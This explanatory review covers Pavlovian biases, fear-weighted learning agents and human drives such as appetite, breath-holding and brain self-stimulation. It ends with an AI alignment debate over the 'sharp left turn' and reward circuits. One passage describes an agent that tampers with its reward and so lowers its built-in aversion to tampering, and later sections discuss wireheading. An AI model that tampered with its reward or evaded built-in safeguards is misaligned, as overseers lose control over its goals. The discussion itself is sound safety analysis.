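Suppose w starts at 0.5, so L = 0. For the no-go-to-win picture, p is 0.5 and q for holding back is 0.8. If the person holds back and gets a reward, L changes by ln(0.5/0.8) = −0.47, and w falls to 0.38. If no reward comes, L changes by ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.92, and w rises to 0.71. A missing reward has the larger effect because the instrumental system gave reward a higher probability. If holding back brings a reward 80% of the time, L falls by about 0.19 per trial on average. If the chance of reward is 50% whatever the person does, and the 0.8 came from a lucky streak, L rises by about 0.22 per trial on average.

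Dorfman and Gershman tested this with three shapes. People had to press for one shape and hold back for another, and the right choice won money 75% of the time. The third shape was a decoy, which paid off half the time whatever people did in the low-control condition, and 80% of the time when they pressed in the high-control condition. The rules for the other two shapes stayed the same, but the model's learner uses a single w for all three. An uncontrollable decoy should therefore make people press more often for the shape that requires holding back.

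The gap between accuracy on go-to-win and no-go-to-win was slightly larger with the uncontrollable decoy, by 0.31 standard deviations among 185 people who each saw one kind of decoy and by 0.18 among 129 who saw both. Both differences were barely statistically significant. The researchers excluded anyone who scored below 30% on any shape, which probably removed some of the people with the strongest bias. A model in which w changed with experience fitted much better than one with a fixed w, and the bias faded over the session, as the theory predicts.

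In *Neural signatures of arbitration between Pavlovian and instrumental action selection*, Gershman, Guitart-Masip and Cavanagh (2021) applied the same model to the data from 2012 and 2013. The version with a changing w again fitted best, and frontal theta was weaker when w was high (p < 0.05). They suggest that effort is worthwhile only when actions affect the outcome, so theta would increase when people believe they have control, and this would suppress the built-in response. The theta result fits Cavanagh's findings but doesn't independently support them, because both analyses used the same recordings. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, at the lower front of the brain, rose with w, the opposite of what most earlier studies would have predicted.

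Later tests of controllability have given less clear results. *Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation above the Medial Prefrontal Cortex Facilitates Decision-Making* (2021) reports a planned comparison between people with high and low control over outcomes. A simple index of the bias did not differ between the groups, though the weight in the fitted model changed in the expected direction. Losing control probably strengthens built-in responses somewhat, but it doesn't come close to explaining why some people hold back almost every time and others almost never.

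### A bias in choosing or a bias in learning?

The same errors could come from distorted learning, rather than from a picture that distorts people's choice after they have learned the right values. Dorfman and Gershman discuss an experiment by Swart and colleagues in which people learned faster from a reward that followed a press than from one that followed holding back, and were slow to learn from a punishment that followed holding back. With a learning rate of 0.5 for rewarded presses instead of 0.3, the lucky first press in the earlier example would raise Q(go) to 3.5 rather than 2.1, even without πV. Dorfman and Gershman acknowledge that their model does not cover this learning bias.

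People's preferences after the task suggest some bias in learning. Cavanagh's participants liked the go-to-avoid-losing picture better than the no-go-to-avoid-losing picture, and πV can't easily explain that because nobody had to press or hold back in the preference test. A 2026 experiment on obsessive-compulsive disorder, *Impaired midfrontal‑motor theta phase synchronization characterizes maladaptive motivational behavior*, also found that participants preferred pictures that called for a press, more strongly than the difference in winnings could explain.

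The two biases probably coexist. *Frontal network dynamics reflect neurocomputational mechanisms for reducing maladaptive biases* found no link between theta and the learning bias, either when the picture appeared or when the outcome did. If theta does reflect control, that control seems to affect the choice but not the learning bias. A person could then resist the pull of a picture and still misjudge the value of holding back.

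### Is the bias stable within a person?

Researchers often use the task to compare people, such as those with and without anxiety, which only makes sense if someone with a strong bias today will still have one in a few weeks. The average pattern replicates easily, but individual scores are much less reliable. Among Saeedpour's 114 returning participants, the correlation between sessions two weeks apart was 0.40 for a simple measure of the bias and 0.25 for the fitted weight. Psychologists usually want at least 0.7. In *Test-Retest Reliability of Two Computationally-Characterised Affective Bias Tasks*, Pike, Tan and colleagues (2024) retested 58 people after at least two weeks and found that accuracy on no-go-to-win had poor reliability. Moutoussis and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.10 for the fitted weight over 6 to 18 months.

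Practice seems to be part of the problem. Zorowitz, Karni and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Reliability of the Pavlovian Go/No-Go Task for Computational Psychiatry Research*, turned the task into a game about repairing robots and tested 103 people up to four times in a month. A coloured light told players whether they could win or lose points. From the second session most of them made almost no mistakes, and the bias shrank by half or more. The researchers suspect that players noticed that each set of four robots contained one of every type. A player who knew that one of the winning robots needed a press could then work out that the other should be left alone.

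For another 110 people, the researchers removed this shortcut by using 24 robots, each for only 8 to 12 trials, in unpredictable mixtures. The bias was larger and shrank less between sessions. The correlation between sessions rose from 0.40 to 0.71 for the tendency to press for a win, and from 0.47 to 0.69 for the tendency to hold back under threat. Both experiments used the same statistical method, so the new design probably explains much of the improvement. That method corrects for measurement error, so these correlations aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

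The bias therefore looks like a moderately stable trait over two weeks, at least while people are still learning. Players who could use the shortcut to deduce the answer showed less of the bias, which gives some support to Dayan and colleagues' suspicion that planning protects against built-in responses. The support is limited because the second version also gave players less practice with each robot.

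### When the learner sets the weight

If Dorfman and Gershman are right, a built-in response influences behavior only while the learner doubts that its actions matter. In the example above, L fell by about 0.19 per trial. At that rate, w would drop from 0.5 to about 0.13 after ten trials and below 0.0001 after fifty. This is ideal for a person trying to win money, because the built-in response serves as a first guess until they have better information.

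In an artificial agent, the same arrangement would be a poor safeguard. A more capable learner predicts the results of its actions better, so it would reduce the weight of its built-in responses sooner. A learner that wrongly estimated that it was in control would also reduce the weight, possibly when the protection mattered most. The rule also compares only how well the two systems predict reward. An agent that had found a way to tamper with its reward and could accurately predict the result would raise its estimate of its own control and give even less weight to a built-in aversion to tampering.

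A designer could instead set a minimum for w that the learner can't change, but the learner would then make more mistakes. Suppose holding back is rewarded 75% of the time and pressing 25%, and the learner knows this. If it chooses with a sharpness of 5, like the simulated pigeon, it will press by mistake on about 8% of trials when w is 0 and about 21% when w is held at 0.2, however long it practises. A designer could also let w vary with something other than the learner's belief in its own control, as *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* does by tying the influence of fear to uncertainty about outcomes. The drive's influence on choices then depends on whether the learner can affect that measure.

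## Artificial explorers with a separate fear signal

A robot that learns by trial and error can be destroyed while finding out what is dangerous. Most learning programs combine pains and rewards into one score, so they will accept heavy early damage if the later gains are large enough. That is reasonable for an agent that can recover, but not for one that may not survive to collect the gains. In *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* (2025), Mahajan, Tong, Lee and Seymour gave simulated explorers a separate fear system that makes them tend to withdraw from places where they expect pain. The system's influence depends on how much outcomes still surprise the agent, whereas in Dorfman and Gershman's model the corresponding influence depends on whether the agent's actions seem to affect outcomes.

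### A fear value learned only from pain

The explorer's instrumental learner estimates a value Q for each action in each place. It learns from the full reward R, which is positive for goals and negative for pains. The fear system receives only the pain:

p = −min(R, 0)

A reward of −0.1 becomes p = 0.1, and any positive reward becomes p = 0. From this signal the system learns a fear value V, the discounted pain that the agent can expect from a place:

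new V = V + α(p + γV(next place) − V)

In each place, some moves count as withdrawal. The agent is more likely to choose a move the stronger it is, and the strengths are

- for a withdrawal move, (1 − ω)Q + ωV
- for any other move, (1 − ω)Q

This is much like the pigeon's formula, with fear in place of the attraction to food. The difference is in ω, which changes with experience. The agent keeps a running average, Ω, of the size of the instrumental learner's prediction errors δ, ignoring whether they are good or bad. With the settings from the main simulation,

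new Ω = 0.94Ω + 0.06|δ|

ω = 6.5Ω, up to a maximum of 1

Mahajan and colleagues wanted the agent to be most cautious early on, when its predictions are poor. But Ω starts at zero, so a new agent has no fear until something surprises it. Pleasant and painful surprises count equally, so a first pain of 0.1 raises ω to only about 0.04, while a first arrival at a goal worth 1 would raise it to 0.39. If every later prediction were correct, ω would halve about every eleven updates.

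As in Dorfman and Gershman's model, the built-in response therefore fades sooner in a learner that predicts better, even if the danger is as great as before. Whether this matters depends on how well Q alone keeps the agent safe once the response has faded.

### Fixed and flexible fear in simulated worlds

The main test was a grid with a goal worth 1 and scattered painful cells worth −0.1. One move in ten slipped sideways. Each agent made 1,000 journeys, and the researchers averaged the results over ten runs. They compared agents by total pain and total steps, not by total reward, because every completed journey earned the same reward for reaching the goal.

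With a fixed weight of 0.5, the agent accumulated less pain than with 0.1 but took more steps. At 0.9 it did badly on both measures, because it kept withdrawing and wandered for a long time before finding the goal. The flexible agent was almost as safe as the one at 0.5 and needed far fewer steps. Its weight settled at 0.42 rather than falling to zero, because the slips remained unpredictable.

That comparison somewhat favours the flexible agent, because the researchers searched for the best settings of its two constants in each environment but compared it with only three fixed weights. However, they checked that nearby settings gave similar results, and they claim only that suitable settings exist.

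A flexible weight has a clearer advantage when the world changes. On the 500th journey, Mahajan and colleagues moved the goal from one corner to another. The agent with a fixed weight of 0.5 rigidly repeated its old behavior, while the flexible agent found the new goal efficiently. The researchers also tested a maze with painful walls and a world with a moving predator that took 1 point from the agent and ended the journey. A different fixed weight worked best in each world.

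Too much fear can increase pain. In a grid with three routes to the goal, raising the fixed fear weight to about 0.7 reduced pain. Above that, total pain rose because the agent searched the painless areas for so long that it occasionally slipped into painful ones more times overall. In another simulation, the agent started in a painful place and could "immobilise" itself, which meant staying there and receiving the same pain again. With a constant fear weight, it often stayed until the journey timed out after 100 steps. The purely instrumental agent and the flexible one both escaped. Mahajan and colleagues offer this as a model of chronic pain, in which fear of moving stops a person from discovering that moving would help.

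### Jellyfish that sting in virtual reality

To look for flexible fear in people, the researchers put 28 volunteers in a virtual sea. On each of 240 trials, a jellyfish turned one of four colours, and the volunteer either touched it or pulled their hand back. The wrong choice usually brought a painful electric shock. One colour was safer to touch and another safer to avoid, and the right choice prevented a shock 80% of the time. The other two colours brought shocks half the time whatever the volunteer did. Halfway through the experiment, they began to follow the same 80% rules.

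The volunteers received 89 shocks on average, with a standard deviation of 12.6. Someone choosing at random would average 120, and even someone who knew all the rules from the start would average 66, so they learned a good deal but not everything.

The most direct measures of fear gave no significant results. The tendency to withdraw too often was not quite significant in the first half (p = 0.0504), and its predicted decline between the second and fourth quarters did not appear (p = 0.76). Mahajan and colleagues think these measures are too noisy because they don't distinguish fearful withdrawals from random ones.

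They therefore compared models of the volunteers' choices, using a score that estimates how badly each model would predict new data. A model with learning alone scored 8,202. Adding a constant preference for touching or withdrawing lowered the score to 7,960. A fixed fear weight lowered it to 7,948, and a flexible weight to 7,864, so fear helped much more when its weight could change. Models that also predicted reaction times showed the same pattern.

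The result suggests that the volunteers' bias changed during the session, but not necessarily because the shocks became more predictable. Two of the colours went from uncontrollable to controllable and none went the other way, so the bias might equally have faded because people got used to the shocks or the task. The researchers acknowledge that a stricter test would also make some outcomes less certain over time.

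### What one summed reward forgets

A simulated T-shaped maze shows why a separate fear system might be useful. The left arm ended in a reward of 0.1. The right arm ended in a reward of 1, but even its safest path involved at least 0.5 in pain. After discounting, the right arm was slightly better overall, and an agent with no fear system chose each arm about equally often. As the fixed fear weight increased, the agents avoided the painful arm and took the smaller reward.

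An agent with one summed reward learns a single value for the right arm. Ignoring discounting, this value is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, the same as for a painless path to a reward of 0.5. If the prize rises to 10, the value becomes 9.5, and the pain hardly affects it. A later gain can therefore outweigh an earlier harm. The value doesn't record the harm separately, though the agent hasn't learned that the path is harmless.

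In the fear system, the expected pain of that path stays at 0.5 whether the prize is 1 or 10. Mahajan and colleagues call this an "un-erasable" memory. Rewards can't erase it, but the update rule still lowers V after visits without pain. With their learning rate of 0.1, ten visits that each led straight to a place with no fear value would reduce V from 1 to 0.35. They told reviewers that successful avoidance does not overwrite the fear response, but their rule seems to imply that it gradually does.

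The fear system also has to experience a pain before it can learn from it, so it can't learn to avoid death this way. Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, address this problem by giving an agent a few examples of dangerous behaviour. A network stores these examples as short sequences of images and compares them with what the agent is seeing now. The closer the match, the stronger the fear signal. In a simulated street where a fatal mistake ended the attempt without any penalty, the agent learned to avoid the fatal places.

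But Sanchez and colleagues add this fear to the agent's ordinary reward as an extra term. The agent can fear something it has never experienced, but a large enough reward could still outweigh the fear. The source of a fear signal is a separate design choice from whether the agent can trade it against reward.

### When a reward outbids the fear

A separate pain channel protects the agent's memory of pain, but the agent must still combine fear with everything else when it acts. A reviewer of *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* objected that a fixed linear blend is not strictly "safe", because a large enough expected reward will lead the agent to its death.

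A one-step example bears this out. Suppose a prize worth G lies just beyond a hazard that does 1 unit of harm. The instrumental learner values going for the prize at G − 1 and withdrawing at 0, and the fear value is 1. The strengths are then

- for going, (1 − ω)(G − 1)
- for withdrawing, ω

They are equal when G = 1/(1 − ω). With no fear, the agent favors any prize above 1. At ω = 0.5 the prize must exceed 2, and at ω = 0.9 it must exceed 10. The table gives the probability that the agent goes for the prize with a choice sharpness of 5, the same as the simulated pigeon's. The last column is for a hard veto, which removes the action whatever the prize.

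| Prize | No fear (ω = 0) | ω = 0.5 | ω = 0.9 | Hard veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 8% | 1% | 0% |
| 2 | 99% | 50% | 2% | 0% |
| 4 | over 99% | 99% | 5% | 0% |
| 20 | over 99% | over 99% | 99% | 0% |

Even a modest prize is dangerous if the agent passes it often. At ω = 0.5, an agent that meets a prize of 1 ten times has a 55% chance of going for it at least once. The agent resists prizes of every size only at ω = 1, where reward has no influence on it.

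The same reviewer suspected that an ordinary learner with larger punishments would behave the same way. In this example, the suspicion is right. Multiplying the harm by 1/(1 − ω) in a single summed reward gives the same trade-off between reward and harm. It also gives the same probabilities if one multiplies the sharpness by 1 − ω, which lowers it from 5 to 2.5 at ω = 0.5 and to 0.5 at ω = 0.9. The two designs can differ on longer routes, where fear attaches to places and the weight changes with experience. But Mahajan and colleagues did not run the comparison, and the reviewer still listed its absence as a weakness in the final round.

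They replied that a separate channel protects the agent against large rewards "up to a point", and added to the paper that they do not argue that the fear system is necessary. They see it as a plausible way for a brain to give punishment more weight, since researchers know more about the brain circuits for fear than about any that simply scale up punishment. The other two reviewers were much more favourable, and the journal called the evidence convincing. It does seem convincing that flexible fear can reduce pain without adding many steps, but not that it prevents disaster.

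The reviewer proposed discarding any plan whose expected harm exceeds a fixed threshold. Mahajan and colleagues agreed that this could work better in some situations, especially for an agent that plans, which theirs does not. A threshold avoids having to weigh harm against reward, but someone still has to set it. In the main grid, one move in twenty slips to a given side, so each step past a lethal cell would carry a 5% risk of death. A threshold below 5% would rule out that path even if it were the only way out, and a higher one would allow the risk. The rule also depends on the estimate of harm, so it will fail if that estimate has faded or if the learner can influence it.

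### Cue biases that agree with the planner

Mahajan and colleagues' explorers have no planner that their fear could oppose. *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agents Navigation* (Shan, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) combines built-in biases with a planner. Four simulated agents search a walled area of 24 by 36 metres for a radio beacon, and the mission ends when they can locate it to within half a metre. The biases draw the agents toward doorways, or "gates", because these often lead to a clear line of sight to the beacon, and away from areas without GPS, because an agent there loses track of its own position.

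Each agent has a habitual learner and a planner that replays remembered moves to improve its estimates. The agent weights the two by reliability, based on how often each has predicted almost correctly. If the planner has been nearly right nine times out of ten and the habitual learner six, their scores are 9 × 11/1 = 99 and 6 × 11/4 = 16.5, so the planner gets 86% of the weight. The agent then adds the bias towards gates and away from GPS-free areas.

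A "motivational gate" represents the agent's bodily needs. It produces a number M, which is 0.4 times the share of the battery used plus 0.4 times the share of mission time used. The agent subtracts 0.6M from every reward, so the penalty for each step grows to as much as 0.48 as its battery and time run out. A higher M also makes its choices less random. This drive is much cruder than the need for sodium, which changed the value of one particular taste, because the gate lowers the reward for every step, whatever the agent finds there.

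Shan and colleagues compared four designs over 40 runs: a habitual learner alone, with cue biases, with a planner, and with both. The design with both settled on an efficient route fastest, after about 200 missions, and the habitual learner alone was much slower. Adding the motivational gate sped up learning in every design. After training, agents with a planner but no cue biases still found the beacon, though their paths skirted the edge of the GPS-free area. Agents with the biases turned away well before reaching that area.

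Guidi, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Autonomous Agents*, had found a similar result in 60 runs of a simpler version, where agents with cue biases became competent far earlier than those without. The faster learning is useful, but neither experiment tested biases that conflicted with the planner's goal. Gates helped the agents locate the beacon, and losing GPS made finding it harder. Guidi and colleagues also describe setting a cue's value according to how much the agents' task reward improved after they encountered it, which makes the bias agree with the task by design.

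This aversion is also not a separate signal, unlike Mahajan and colleagues' fear signal. Shan and colleagues add 8 points to the ordinary reward when the agent enters a gate and subtract 8 when it enters a GPS-free area. The habitual learner, the planner and the cue system all learn from the total, which also includes 100 points for completing the mission. By their formula, the strength of the push away from a GPS-free area equals the size of the agent's learned value for its current position, whether that value is good or bad. There would be no push in a place where good and bad prospects cancelled out.

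An equivalent of the pigeons' omission schedule would put the beacon where the agents could reach it only through a GPS-free area, or add gates that led nowhere. The cue bias has a fixed weight, so a reliable planner could not reduce it, and it might hold the agents back as the light held the pigeons. To make this a real conflict, the designers would have to leave the cue points out of the planner's reward. Otherwise the planner would also learn to avoid the area, and nobody could tell which part of the agent was responsible for the avoidance.

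## People who plan around their own drives

Shan and colleagues' agents never had a reason to work against their built-in aversion, because it agreed with their plans. People often do, and they know enough about their own drives to act on those reasons. In the formula from the salt experiment, the appeal of a cue is u(predicted outcome, state of the body), where u is a fixed function. People can't change u by thinking, but they can choose which outcomes it is applied to, or take a drug that changes the state of the body.

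### Getting round a drive

The simplest way to plan around a drive is to satisfy it without the result it evolved to produce. Saccharin is sweet but supplies no energy, and couples who use contraception have sex without conceiving. Both stay pleasant because the circuits responsible react to taste and touch, not to calories or children. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026) gives the example of refined sugar, which short-circuits the drive for nutrition. The same review points out that a drive can also miss its purpose without any planning. Caribou time their migration by the length of the day, but the plants they eat respond to temperature, so climate change has put the two out of sync. Unlike the caribou, people who use contraception know that they are bypassing what the drive evolved for.

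A person can also block the sense that sets off a drive. Suppose the shortest way to work goes through a passage that stinks. Disgust discourages a person from walking through it, but not from wearing a mask, because when they picture walking through in a mask, they imagine no smell.

Guz, Noble and colleagues similarly weakened the urge to breathe by injecting a local anaesthetic into two pairs of nerves that carry signals from the body to the brain. Parkes (2005) reports in *Breath-holding and its breakpoint* that their three volunteers could then hold their breath for about three times as long and with less distress, though they still needed air.

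People need a different method for cigarettes, because smoking risks changing what they want. If a cigarette gains value the way the rat's light did, its value stays at 0 for someone who never smokes one, even though they still have the circuit that would have produced the reward.

People don't protect all their desires like this. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes says he would accept coming to prefer strawberry ice cream to chocolate, but would mind very much if his hypothalamus and brainstem gradually made him stop loving his children. (He has also considered when the designers of an artificial agent should stop its desires from updating.)

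### Drugs that reduce an appetite

The most direct method is to change the drive itself. The gut releases the hormone GLP-1 after a meal, and some brain cells also make it. Semaglutide and similar drugs mimic GLP-1, and tirzepatide also mimics a second gut hormone. Doctors prescribe them for diabetes and obesity.

Martin, Carmichael and colleagues (2025), in *Tirzepatide on ingestive behavior in adults with overweight or obesity*, tested whether tirzepatide reduces appetite or helps people resist it. They gave 114 adults weekly tirzepatide, a weekly placebo or a daily dose of an older GLP-1 drug, and offered them a lunch where they could eat as much as they liked. Before treatment, the tirzepatide group ate about 930 kilocalories. Their intake fell by about 525 kilocalories more than the placebo group's after three weeks, and by about 690 more after six. The tirzepatide group also reported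 less hunger and fewer cravings for sweet and fatty foods, though not for fruit and vegetables.

Their scores for deliberately restricting what they ate rose by 1.3 points more than the placebo group's (95% confidence interval −0.1 to 2.8). Martin and colleagues conclude that the drug did not affect deliberate restriction, which is a little too strong because the interval includes a modest increase. But hunger clearly fell, so extra willpower is unlikely to be the main explanation. Some of the researchers worked for Eli Lilly, which makes tirzepatide.

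Six weeks is also a short time. *Changes in Eating Behavior and Food Preferences After Semaglutide or Tirzepatide Initiation* cites a trial in which semaglutide suppressed appetite at 20 weeks, but the difference from placebo was no longer significant at 40 and 60 weeks. In another trial, some cravings stayed lower for two years.

The drugs also seem to affect drinking. In *Once-weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder*, Klausen, Justesen and colleagues (2026) treated 108 people with obesity who wanted help with their drinking. Everyone was offered talking therapy, and half received semaglutide for 26 weeks while the rest received a placebo. At the start, they drank heavily on about 17 days out of 30. The share of heavy drinking days fell by 41 percentage points with semaglutide and 26 with placebo. Adjusted for each person's starting level, the difference was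 13.7 points, or about four days a month. Craving also fell more with semaglutide.

Participants reported their own drinking, but a blood marker of alcohol use supports the difference between the groups. It fell in the semaglutide group and did not change in the placebo group, so the placebo group may have cut back less than it reported.

Semaglutide may do more to limit drinking once a person has started than to stop them from starting. *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder* reports an earlier trial of 48 people in which the drug reduced craving and drinks per drinking day, but there was no evidence that it changed how many days people drank. *Semaglutide might reduce how much people with alcohol use disorder drink* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a trial with a similar pattern, in which the drug reduced heavy drinking days but did not meet the trial's main target.

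How the drug does this is less certain. *GLP-1 Receptor Agonists for Treating Alcohol Use Disorder* (Woo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which semaglutide reduced the rise in dopamine that alcohol causes in the nucleus accumbens of male mice. That would make alcohol less rewarding. But 57% of Klausen's semaglutide group had nausea, compared with 7% of the placebo group. *When weight-loss drugs reduce drinking* gives reduced reward, weight loss and aversion caused by the treatment as possible explanations. If nausea is responsible, the drug mainly set another drive against the desire for alcohol rather than weakening that desire. Some participants may also have worked out from their nausea which treatment they were getting, despite the blindfolds and headphones they wore during injections.

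The patients used a plan to change a drive that they could not simply ignore. They already wanted to drink less before they received the drug, which is why they had asked for help.

### Holding one's breath and refusing food

Without a mask or a drug, a person has to resist a drive by will, and how well this works depends on what the drive controls. When someone holds their breath, they keep their chest still, but the brainstem keeps producing the rhythm of breathing. Parkes infers this from the heart, which normally speeds up slightly with each breath in. In ten people who held their breath for several minutes after breathing oxygen, this rhythm in heart rate continued from the start of the breath-hold.

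Adults normally cannot hold their breath until they pass out. Five people who started with full lungs of ordinary air gave up when the oxygen pressure in their lungs had fallen from about 100 mmHg to 62 and the carbon dioxide pressure had risen from about 40 to 54. People usually lose consciousness when oxygen in the blood falls below about 27 mmHg or carbon dioxide reaches 90 to 120, so these five stopped well before either limit.

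An experiment by Fowler in 1954 suggests that breathing doesn't restart simply because these gases reach a fixed level. Eight people held their breath for as long as they could, then took eight breaths of a gas low in oxygen and high in carbon dioxide. Although this made their blood gas levels worse, they could immediately hold their breath for another 20 seconds. Moving the chest evidently brings relief even when the inhaled gas doesn't improve the blood. Parkes suspects that signals from the diaphragm contribute, but finds no simple explanation that fits all the evidence.

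Trained divers can resist for much longer. *Respiratory system responses to a maximal apnoea* (Hubbard, Cross and colleagues, 2024) lists the records as 11 minutes 35 seconds for men and 9 minutes 7 seconds for women. Records set after breathing pure oxygen are about twice as long. Roughly halfway through a breath-hold, the diver's breathing muscles begin to contract involuntarily. No air enters, because the diver deliberately keeps the glottis, the opening between the vocal cords, shut. The contractions become stronger and more frequent until the diver takes a breath. By then, oxygen pressure in the arteries can be as low as 20 mmHg, which would make most people pass out.

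So the drive's own route to the breathing muscles doesn't alone determine when a breath-hold ends. *Mechanisms of sympathetic regulation during Apnea* distinguishes the point at which the diaphragm starts to move from the later point at which a person can no longer keep the airway closed. According to *The application of breath-holding in sports*, willpower matters as much as physiology in the struggle between those points. In the experiments Parkes reviews, distraction lengthened breath-holds by 13–19% and repeated attempts by 37%. The urge to breathe acts both as a fixed response, which moves the diaphragm, and as a fixed evaluation, which makes holding on increasingly unpleasant.

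Both depend on the body detecting the problem. Parkes describes five patients with a rare disorder who apparently could not sense the levels of oxygen or carbon dioxide in their blood. They held their breath for almost twice as long as other people, and the experimenters had to tell four of the five to breathe.

Hunger has no comparable way to end a fast. A brainstem circuit can swallow food but can't pick it up and put it in the mouth. Hunger can only make eating more attractive, and a determined person can still refuse. *Intermittent Fasting* reports that the Irish hunger strikers Bobby Sands, Terence MacSwiney and Joseph Murphy died after 66, 74 and 76 days, respectively. These times are close to the physical limit. *From Fasting to Caloric Restriction* puts survival without food at roughly 40 to 80 days for someone who keeps drinking, with a risk of irreversible damage after 15 to 30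 days.

The strikers show that a person can refuse food until death, but not that most people could, because those who give up after a few days are less likely to be recorded. A long fast can also affect the planner. *Providing health care in politically charged contexts* warns that starvation can cause confusion and delusions that severely impair decision-making, so a refusal in the tenth week may be less considered than one in the first.

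The urge to breathe has authority over nearly everyone by the standard used for Estes and Skinner's rats, though training delays its effect. Hunger did not change what the strikers did, so it had authority over them only in the weaker sense that it may have changed what they wanted.

### Working directly for reward

A planner that can work around one drive might instead try to stimulate the brain's reward machinery directly. James Olds discovered by accident that this was possible. According to a National Academy of Sciences memoir (2024), he put a rat with an electrode in its brain in an open area and pressed a button to give it quarter-second pulses of current. He noticed that the rat kept returning to where it had received the last pulse.

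Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, let rats press a lever to stimulate their own brains. The rats pressed repeatedly just for a brief pulse in the septal area, a region near the middle of the brain, and learned about as fast as they would for a natural reward (NeuWrite West, *Olds & Milner, 1954*). Some of Olds's later rats pressed for 24 hours without rest, as often as 5,000 times an hour, according to Macmillan's *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain*. Bursten and Delgado (1958) extended the finding to monkeys in *Positive reinforcement induced by intracerebral stimulation in the monkey*.

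Rats don't always seek the strongest current available. Stein and Ray (1959) gave two rats a pair of levers. Both levers delivered the same pulses, but one slightly raised the current for the next press and the other lowered it. Over four to six hours, both rats switched between the levers and kept the current within a fairly narrow range. Stronger current may have become unpleasant, so this isn't evidence that the rats had had enough reward.

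A rat with only one lever also has little else to do, so a better test offers it another reward. Routtenberg and Lindy did this in 1965 by giving rats a short daily session with one lever for food and another for stimulation. Some rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus neglected the food so badly that they starved, but rats with septal electrodes kept eating. In 1994 Conover and Shizgal let rats choose between stimulation and a sugar solution, and found that a concentrated solution could compete with weak stimulation. Direct reward can therefore override hunger, depending on where the electrode is, how strong the current is and what other rewards are available.

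At least one human case is similar. In 1986 Portenoy and colleagues described a woman whose surgeons had implanted an electrode in her thalamus to relieve chronic pain. The electrode also produced erotic feelings, and she stimulated herself all day, neglecting her family and her hygiene. At times she recognized the problem and begged her family to limit her access to the device, but she soon demanded it back.

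Most people know that their pleasures come from brain activity, but they don't make that activity their only goal. Byrnes distinguishes a weak drive to wirehead, which is wanting more reward, all else being equal, from a strong one, which is wanting nothing else. He thinks nearly everyone has only the weak kind. One reason he gives is that learning stops once the brain predicts a reward correctly.

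Suppose a child has learned that sweets bring a reward of 1, and later reads that the pleasure comes from certain neurons. The next sweet still brings the 1 she expected, so the prediction error is 0 and the idea of stimulating those neurons gains no value. But if an electrode delivers an unpredicted reward of 5, the error is 5, and the desire for current can grow quickly.

This argument rests on a learning rule rather than an experiment, but it fits both the ordinary person and the woman with the electrode. It also suggests that declining to wirehead is easier for people who have never tried it, just as refusing cigarettes is easier for people who have never smoked.

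### What evolution wanted and what people want

AI safety researchers disagree about what these facts imply for training artificial agents. Two 2022 essays, Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* and Nate Soares's essay on what he calls the "sharp left turn", compare evolution to a training process. Natural selection favoured traits that left more copies of an organism's genes, and it produced people who eat because they are hungry and have sex because they enjoy it. When people became clever enough to work out what these drives were for, they did not adopt that purpose as their own, and they invented condoms so that they could have sex without reproducing. Soares expects the good behaviour of artificial agents to break down in a similar way when their abilities suddenly improve.

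Quintin Pope and Alex Turner think researchers should compare people's values with the rewards their own brains produce, rather than with what evolution selected for. In the 2023 essay *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope argues that evolution shapes values only indirectly, by selecting genes that build a learning brain and its reward circuits. A person's values then form within one lifetime, from what those circuits reward. Compared this way, the match looks much better, since people whose circuits reward closeness to their children and friends usually come to care about them. Turner argues in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward strengthens the thoughts and actions that led to it without necessarily becoming a goal itself, which would explain why most people decline to wirehead.

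Contraception shows that an intelligent agent won't necessarily adopt its designer's purpose just because it understands that purpose. But it doesn't settle the disagreement between the two sides, because both can explain it. Yudkowsky and Soares can say that natural selection failed to give people the goal of spreading their genes, and Pope can answer that there was no reason to expect people to care about spreading their genes, since their brains never rewarded them for it.

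Parental love is better evidence for Pope and Turner. If a parent would refuse a pill that replaced love for their child with an equally pleasant feeling, that parent cares about the child, not just the reward. But evolution had a vast number of generations to discard reward circuits that produced neglectful parents. Designers of artificial agents can't count on that many attempts, so the success of parental love doesn't show that a first attempt at a reward rule would do as well.

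People's refusal to wirehead is weaker evidence than it seems, because very few have had the chance. The woman with the electrode did have the chance, and her attachment to her family did not protect her. One patient can't show what most people would do, but addiction is far more common and provides similar evidence.

The hunger strikers pose a problem for anyone who wants to control an agent through its drives. They fit Turner's claim that learned values can be about something other than reward, since nothing they gained from the fast could have made up for the hunger. But because they valued something other than reward, they could also override a drive that evolution should have made strong. GLP-1 drugs raise a related problem, because people take them to weaken drives they would rather not have. Few would take a drug to stop loving their children, so whether a drive stays strong may depend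 on whether the person, given their learned values, wants to keep it.

Much of the dispute comes from asking two different questions, and sugar shows why both matter. The reward circuit for sweetness reliably made people like sweet things, as Pope and Turner would expect. This served its purpose while sweetness mostly came from fruit. Once people learned to refine sugar, the same liking began to harm them, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect. Even a designer who could predict exactly what an agent would come to want would still have to foresee what it might later find or invent to satisfy that want.

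## A proposal modelled on the brain

People come to care about refined sugar, debts, exam grades and soy sauce, although no gene describes any of them. Steven Byrnes has proposed an explanation of how a small fixed system could give a large learner desires about things the fixed system can't represent. He hopes that designers of a future AI could use the same arrangement, but he isn't sure it would hold if the learner became far more capable.

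### Two subsystems

Byrnes's *Two subsystems*, an instalment of his online series that he revised in January 2026, divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem contains the parts that "learn from scratch", meaning that their outputs are useless early in life, like those of a neural network with random settings, and become useful only through experience. Byrnes puts more than 90% of the human brain in this subsystem, including the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. The steering subsystem is the rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* presents the split as a hypothesis, though most of his theory depends on it.

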